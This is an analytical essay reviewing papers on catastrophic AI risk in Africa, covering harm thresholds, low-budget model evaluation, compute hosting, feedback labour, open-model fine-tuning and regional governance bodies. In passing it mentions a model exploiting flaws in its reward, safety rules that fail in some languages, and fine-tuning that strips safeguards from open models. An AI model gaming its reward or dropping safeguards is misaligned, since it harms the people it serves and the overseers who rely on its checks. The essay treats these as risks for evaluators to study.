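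The paper's complaint now applies more strongly to Anthropic, because the ruin of Kenya's economy would probably not destabilise global systems. It is weaker against the American states, because a threshold of 5% of GDP is lower than $1 billion only in countries with a GDP below $20 billion. A $3 billion disaster in Kenya, for example, would exceed the $1 billion threshold in California's law but not the 5% threshold designed for Africa.

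### Is there an African kind of misalignment?

Most of the paper deals with existing dangers that AI makes worse. With misalignment, the AI system itself is the danger, and Ireri and colleagues conclude that this danger doesn't take a distinctly African form. Training methods work the same way everywhere, so a model that learns to exploit a flaw in its reward will do so in Lagos or London. African developers also use the same model architectures as everyone else. African data does differ, but they regard it as one sample of human behaviour in general. A model that goes wrong on it has failed to generalise, which can happen anywhere.

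They think African settings are likelier to expose these universal failures, because a model meets languages and conditions there that were rare in its training. Their example is a model whose safety rules don't hold in every language and which someone uses to design a toxic agent, in a region where public health services are already under strain. (This looks more like misuse than misalignment, since the model is doing what its user wants.)

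The step about data is the weakest. Two failures can have the same cause and still differ in practice, and developers may never find a fault that appears only in Hausa unless somebody tests in Hausa. But the conclusion is modest and fits the 2024 paper, which found no special African vulnerability to misalignment. It also gives people elsewhere a self-interested reason to fund African testing, because a fault found in Kisumu may well be present in a model used worldwide.

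### Testing on a small budget

Frontier models are expensive to test. Ireri and colleagues calculate that, at early 2026 prices, a project that needs 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) could cost $6,000 a month. But at the $10 per million tokens they quote, 50 million tokens cost $500, so $6,000 looks more like the bill for a year, or for much heavier use. Hardware to run a large open model costs between $40,000 and $300,000, even second-hand.

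They suggest that researchers start with inexpensive studies of what could go wrong. Researchers can look at similar past events, or ask AI specialists what a model can do and local health officials or conflict analysts what would follow. Where few people are online, they should trace indirect routes, such as AI-written disinformation that reaches villages by radio or text message. For conflict zones, they could test whether a model will write incitement that exploits local ethnic divisions. They would then run fuller tests only on the risks that look severe.

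The paper recommends free testing tools such as Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute. A small model can handle routine cases and pass the difficult ones to an expensive model. Researchers can also compress open models to run on cheaper machines, share computers, and apply to AI companies for grants and free credits. Where local data is scarce, they can use a frontier model to generate African scenarios. This is risky, because a model with little information about rural Kenya may introduce errors into the test.

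A different drawback of free credits is that the company can withdraw them, which is a problem for a researcher whose job is to find faults in its product. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, asking who designed each one and who controlled the computers, data, money and access to models. Where Africans designed the tests but did not control those resources, they had partial independence at most. Adan and Wiaterek are past co-authors of Abungu's, though their paper doesn't cite the one by Ireri and colleagues.

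Kenya's part in the 2025 joint test shows the same limit. Its AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran the models, and the scoring used tools designed elsewhere. Poverty cannot be the whole explanation, since there is no record that Canada, a rich country, ran models in these exercises either.

Adan and colleagues admit that the link between control and independence is partly built into their definitions, and twelve projects is a small sample. Two of the projects achieved high independence at modest cost. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours of processor time for a speech recognition study, and a South African team studying sentiment in local languages combined its own hardware with rented computing. This supports Ireri and colleagues' view that useful testing doesn't have to be expensive.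 But the most capable commercial models run only on computers their makers control, so anyone testing them for severe risks will still depend on those companies.

### Sudden harms and slow ones

The suddenness test fits badly with the 2024 paper, in which Abungu and colleagues described six ways AI could harm the Global South. War and misalignment could easily cause thousands of sudden deaths, but cultural subordination would take decades and might kill nobody. A dictator's massacre of protesters would meet the test, unlike thirty years of surveillance. Whether economic harm counted would depend on its speed. If foreign clients cancelled a country's outsourcing contracts within months, the loss might reach 5% of GDP quickly enough to count. If automation instead cost the country half a percent of GDP each year, the loss would reach about 5% after a decade, which would probably be too gradual.

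The two papers can mostly be reconciled by their different purposes. The 2024 paper was meant to persuade people to care about highly capable AI, so it included every serious way it could hurt the Global South. In 2026, Ireri and colleagues wanted to tell evaluators what to test first. A laboratory can check whether a model will help make a poison, but it can't test what will happen to a society's culture over thirty years. Ireri and colleagues say long-term harms need a different method.

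The reason Ireri and colleagues give for the test is harder to reconcile with the earlier paper. They assume that people may find it easier to manage and recover from harm spread over a long period. That is often true of deaths and financial losses, but much less true of a language that children have stopped learning, or of a government that has used AI to remove everyone who could replace it. The 2024 authors feared authoritarian rule precisely because it might last.

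Slow harms can be existential. If a few rulers gradually gained permanent control of the world, humanity could lose most of its future potential without any single month looking catastrophic. Iluobe and Selvan worry about slow changes of this kind, and cite Ireri and colleagues to support the claim that long-term dependence is building up now. But the 2026 definition largely excludes such changes, so a government that tested only for severe AI risks could miss them.

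## What should African governments do?

Advice to African governments is of little use if they can't affect how AI develops or how it reaches their citizens. Research on governing catastrophic AI risk mostly concerns the United States, China and Europe, where the leading companies and most of the money are. In December 2023 Abungu, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan challenged the underlying assumption that Global South countries can play only a marginal role. They claim that some of these countries may host the computers that train highly capable AI, supply the human feedback that shapes it, have developers who adapt openly released models, and influence international rules. They propose measures for each. Their leading examples are India, Singapore and Brazil, so the claims may not all hold for Africa.

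### Hosting the computers

India had built 18 supercomputers by 2023, and the best, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world. Abungu and colleagues expect national pride to drive further investment, and think the United States is unlikely to deny countries like India the best chips. Companies can also rent space in other people's data centres. Training a model doesn't require constant contact with its users, so the computers can be far from them, and many poorer countries offer cheap land and tax breaks.

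The paper calls on governments to attach conditions to using state-owned supercomputers. Developers would have to report large training runs, and pause a run if the model showed both significant capabilities and signs of misalignment. Private operators would also report large runs and check their customers' identities. Where foreign AI companies rent data centres, governments could impose heavy fines for failing to report, carry out random inspections and cooperate with American or international regulators. The paper accepts that American regulation would probably matter most.

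South Africa is their only African example, because Amazon and Microsoft have data centres there. They put the minimum power needed to train the most capable models at 10 megawatts, and suggest that Amazon's site qualifies because a 10-megawatt solar farm serves it. This is weak evidence, because a solar farm's capacity is a poor guide to the size of the data centre it supplies. That minimum is also badly out of date, because the largest AI sites now draw hundreds of megawatts or more. Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025).

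Recent events support the idea that companies will train models far from home, but not that host governments will have much control. Chinese AI companies had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

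The rule does not ban India or South Africa from buying chips, so the authors' assumption about access still holds. But the US government now has a say in who may use the chips once they arrive. A South African data centre would need American permission to rent a large number of them to a Chinese company, whatever the South African government thought.

### Supplying human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers use their choices to build a second model that scores answers. The developers then train the original model to produce answers that score highly. Abungu and colleagues point out that AI companies hire people in poorer countries for this kind of data work. OpenAI hired Sama, a San Francisco firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, to label data to help limit harmful outputs. Sama reportedly paid Kenyan labellers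 about $13 to $16 a day.

But labelling harmful material is a different task from ranking a model's answers, and there is little evidence that Africans do much of the ranking. For one major study of human feedback, Anthropic used workers in the United States and some freelancers from an online platform. For another, OpenAI used 40 people whose nationalities are unclear.

The paper suggests that governments raise the minimum wage for labellers, require more psychological support for them and tax the firms that employ them. It argues that these measures would make human feedback more expensive and so make highly capable AI harder to build. Because governments may be reluctant to lose business, it suggests attaching conditions to aid and loans to persuade them.

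Higher wages and psychological support may well be good for the workers, but a tax on human feedback is an odd safety measure, because human feedback is one of the main ways of making models safer. The paper assumes that companies will pay because they won't want to release severely misaligned models. But a company might instead use less feedback or move the work to another country. Kenya would then lose jobs, and the models would be no safer. The paper concedes that rich companies might absorb the cost.

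They also recognised that AI systems might take over the work. By December 2024, Abungu and colleagues were listing AI feedback, alongside human feedback, among the most advanced alignment methods. Developers now also train models heavily on tasks a computer can mark, such as mathematics and coding. African labellers still do useful work, but their governments have less power over AI development than was hoped in the 2023 paper.

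### Adapting open models

Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, other people can fine-tune the model by training it further. One technique cut the memory needed to fine-tune a large model from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, which fits on a single graphics processor. Abungu and colleagues fear that somebody could make an open, highly capable model less well aligned while keeping it just as powerful.

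They rely on studies of small models trained to imitate larger ones. An early example, Vicuna, supposedly reached 92% of ChatGPT's quality, with GPT-4 as the judge, but closer testing showed that such models mostly copied ChatGPT's style. A later model, Orca, did better after training on explanations of the larger model's answers. Their argument didn't really depend on this evidence, because if a highly capable model is itself open, anyone who adapts it starts with all its abilities and only has to weaken its safeguards.

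Under their proposals, developers who fine-tune the most advanced models would assess the risks and report them to a government agency. Small developers would have lighter duties at first. Models as capable as the leading ones would need built-in monitoring and a controlled release. If an assessment found severe or very uncertain risks, the developer would need the government's approval.

The premise that powerful models would remain open has held up well. Companies still release them, and the best open models, now Chinese, are only some months behind the leading closed ones. Enforcement is the bigger problem. The authors admit that well-resourced and efficient regulators have "never been a strong suit of most global south countries", but reply that India and Singapore can build them when the goal is important enough, as they have for tax. Those examples don't show that Kenya or Nigeria could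 do the same. In the 62-country AI ranking that the authors cite, South Africa came 55th, Nigeria 60th and Kenya last. Even a good regulator would struggle to find someone who fine-tuned a model on one machine and didn't report it.

### Influencing international rules

More African history supports the fourth claim. South Africa gained a strong voice on nuclear disarmament after dismantling its own weapons. Developing countries have also used their numbers to change how institutions work, as when the Group of 77 got the UN's trade and development body to make decisions by consensus. Abungu and colleagues think such countries are most influential when they share a narrative, meaning a simple account of the problem and of who should solve it, and they give two main examples.

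In the climate negotiations, many developing countries argued that cutting emissions would hinder their growth and that rich countries should do more because they had caused most of the warming. India led this argument at the Paris summit in 2015. Under the Paris Agreement, developed countries should lead with absolute cuts across their whole economies, while developing countries are only encouraged to move towards such targets.

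The other example is access to patented drugs. A 1994 trade agreement required members of the World Trade Organization to protect patents for at least 20 years. As HIV spread, South Africa led developing countries in arguing that public health mattered more than patents, and the African Group called for a special meeting on this. In November 2001, members confirmed at Doha that a government could license other companies to make a patented drug without the owner's consent, and could decide for itself on what grounds to do so. In 2003 they agreed that countries without enough drug factories could import the cheaper copies.

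The authors have "no doubt" that pressure from India and its allies made a big difference in Paris, but the principle of different responsibilities was already in the UN climate convention of 1992. India was also the world's third-largest carbon emitter, so an agreement without it would have achieved much less. No African country has comparable leverage over AI. The drug case is a better precedent for Africa, because African governments led that campaign with little economic power.

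In both cases, though, poorer countries mainly won more freedom for themselves. To reduce catastrophic AI risk, they would have to persuade the United States and China to accept tighter limits on their own companies, which is much harder. The precedents fit the authors' hope less well than their fear that developing countries will come to see highly capable AI as essential for growth, and will then support weak international rules and relax their own laws on data and labour. That forecast already looks good, since Iluobe and Selvan found that every African government they studied presented AI as a means of development.

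The authors want negotiators to include Global South countries from the start, because countries that have to fight for a place may distrust the result. They also want officials to learn about the dangers of misaligned AI as well as the benefits of AI, for example at training conferences.

Africa seems to have little influence over how AI is built, and diplomacy is its most promising route to influence. The only African actors with a significant place in the argument are the African Group, South Africa, Kenya and Uganda. Nigeria appears only in the AI ranking.

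### Preparing for highly capable AI

A year later, Abungu and colleagues moved in the same direction. They doubt that Global South governments can do much to contain highly capable AI once it arrives, partly because it would be hard to know which data centres were running it. The authors knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its society. (Brazil's data protection authority had come close in July 2024, when it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data.) They therefore urge governments to act while the technology is still in development:

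- Governments should appoint expert groups to study highly capable AI specifically, and advise on what to do about it.
- National and regional policies, and eventually laws, should pay special attention to its risks.
- Like-minded countries should form coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments to consider the effects on the Global South.

They also ask researchers and campaigners to pressure their own governments, Western governments and colleagues in Western countries. The recommendations take up less than a page and leave out what a coalition should demand or offer in return. A company could easily agree to "pay special attention" without changing anything.

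### A regional body

Wiaterek and colleagues made a more definite proposal in May 2025. A summit in Kigali had just endorsed the Africa AI Council, which Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, set up to help the continent use AI for development. They recommend two steps:

1. The Council should immediately convene a temporary working group of African experts on AI safety and security. The group would develop a common African position on AI risks, advise the Council and represent it at international meetings. The Council would host the group but leave it enough independence to work with others.
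2. The Council should then arrange for a permanent regional task force. Its experts would make sure that AI models in use met African safety standards, and would give governments research on how AI risks might arise in their own countries. It would also help countries build their own safety units and coordinate them.

They prefer a regional body because few countries could respond quickly alone. Other plans for building national AI governance take 12 months, or even 24 or more, while AI is advancing quickly. A shared task force could pool scarce experts while countries worked on their own strategies, then become a forum for sharing knowledge. They also hope it would protect African markets from the effects of competition between foreign AI powers. This makes sense if governments would otherwise compete for data centres by offering weaker rules.

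Wiaterek and colleagues use "sovereign" capacity to mean having enough African expertise to assess and reduce AI risks without relying too heavily on foreigners. They still want African countries to join international work, as contributors and not just as places that suffer the consequences. The idea is in tension with the 2023 suggestion that lenders and donors use aid and loan conditions to get countries to tax AI labour.

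The authors say Africa's exclusion from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes leaves a critical gap, but Segun and colleagues report that Kenya is a member. The gap is that one country cannot represent the whole continent. It is also unclear how a task force could make foreign companies meet African standards, since that would probably require national laws. Wiaterek and colleagues suggest building on existing organisations, including Abungu's own ILINA, though the brief lists him only as a Cambridge doctoral student.

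### The agenda of August 2025

Abungu is one of 25 authors of the agenda by Segun and colleagues, and is far down the list, so it is poor evidence of his own priorities. It has five parts:

- Governments should base AI policy on human rights, especially those of the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic effects.
- An African AI Safety Institute should test locally developed models, study large-scale risks and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
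- Schools, universities and public campaigns should teach people about AI and its risks.
- A monitoring system should detect deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with tests of its accuracy in at least 25 African languages.
- The African Union should hold an annual forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years. The forum would report on risks, draft model regulations and negotiate jointly with technology companies.

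The agenda builds on an index that found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. The index's data ended in November 2023, so some countries have probably done more since. The agenda also states that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. Kenya took part in the July 2025 joint test under the name of an AI safety institute, so whether that claim holds depends on what counts as one.

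The African Union already supports some of the agenda. Its continental AI strategy calls for an annual safety conference and an expert group on peace and security, and the Union has since appointed the experts. But the agenda is less focused on highly capable AI than Abungu's earlier papers. The monitoring system would deal with disinformation, for instance, and public education would help little against a misaligned system. This may have been necessary to get 25 people to agree, and it probably makes the agenda easier for governments to accept.

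### What has happened since

The nearest thing to the proposed institute is a research hub that the University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance opened in Cape Town in November 2025. It was set up to study both accidental harms from AI and deliberate attacks on AI systems, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025). Rachel Adams, the second author of the August agenda, runs the Global Center, and Chinasa Okolo, who co-wrote the Brookings brief, praised the hub for letting Africa define AI safety for itself. Canadian and British government bodies support the hub, so it is only partly sovereign in the sense Okolo and her co-authors meant. There is no evidence that Abungu was involved.

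Governments have moved more slowly:

- In July 2026 six Francophone West African countries adopted a shared framework for governing AI, as reported by Whitehead (2026), in *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework*. Niyel, an advocacy group, led the initiative.
- In September, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, announced that the country was working on a declaration on AI safety with others, including Australia and Britain. The emphasis is on protecting children, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026), which gives few other details.
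- On 27 October, Eswatini's standards authority and a partner, AICE Africa, launched a centre for AI safety and standards. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) describes plans for a laboratory to test AI against African languages and conditions. The laboratory is still only a proposal, the centre will start with the authority's own internal operations, and any certification service will have to wait for reliable tests and qualified staff.

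It is unclear whether the Africa AI Council ever convened the working group. Smart Africa has continued to emphasise putting AI to use. On 1 December 2026, it and the Digital Impact Alliance launched an AI Leaders Collective to turn Africa's AI priorities into results, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). The Africa Public Interest AI Council, which Njaaga describes in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, appears to be separate from the Africa AI Council. It will advise governments on matters such as public participation, data ownership and risks to democracy.

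Some of these steps resemble what Abungu and his co-authors recommended, but none of the reports credits them. Many other people were asking for similar things.

### Who would do the work, and who wants it done?

All these bodies would need experts, and Africa has very few. If every country appointed a study group and the continent also set up a working group, a task force, an institute and an annual forum, they would compete for the same people. The estimate that at most about ten people in Africa work on AI safety is probably too low, or based on a narrow definition, since the August agenda alone has 25 authors. But several of those authors work in Europe, and even a few dozen experts could not staff so many organisations.

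Money is just as scarce. Britain set aside an initial £100 million for the body that became its AI Security Institute. Foreign donors could pay for an African institute, as they do for the Hub in Cape Town, but the institute would then lose some independence.

The working group therefore looks like the best first step. It could begin with people who already work in the field, and it needs no large computers. It might also give smaller countries information about AI risks that they would not otherwise get. A continental institute can wait until governments know which tests they need and who will pay for them.

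Governments' enthusiasm for AI is harder to overcome than the shortage of staff. Wiaterek and colleagues themselves cite an estimate that AI will contribute $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030. That is roughly the continent's annual GDP, so it is hard to believe as a yearly figure. Still, estimates like this make caution look expensive. Wiaterek and colleagues expected the Council to avoid heavy regulation. A minister who wants foreign investment has little reason to threaten investors with surprise inspections and large fines.

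But governments that want AI are also customers, which gives them some bargaining power. A group of health ministries could refuse to buy a medical system until the supplier showed that it worked in clinics like theirs. The joint negotiations that Segun and colleagues propose could help, especially for small countries. This would be better than asking governments to choose between safety and growth, because a clinic gains nothing from a system that gives bad advice. But it would mainly improve the products sold in Africa, and companies could still develop dangerous systems elsewhere.

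All these proposals rely on governments to protect the public, but Abungu and colleagues warned in 2024 that rulers could use AI to repress their own people. Ugandan police have said that facial recognition cameras helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists fear that the authorities will use such cameras against dissent. Wiaterek and colleagues say that sovereignty should not serve authoritarian ends, without explaining how to prevent that. Some independence for the working group and a firm basis in human rights would help, but governments could still ignore advice they didn't like.

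In 2023, Abungu and colleagues called catastrophic AI risk one of several important concerns, and said it was not obviously the most significant problem anyone could work on. A government that accepts this could reasonably assign a few officials to the subject and share the cost of expert advice with its neighbours, rather than take money from hospitals to build a national AI laboratory.
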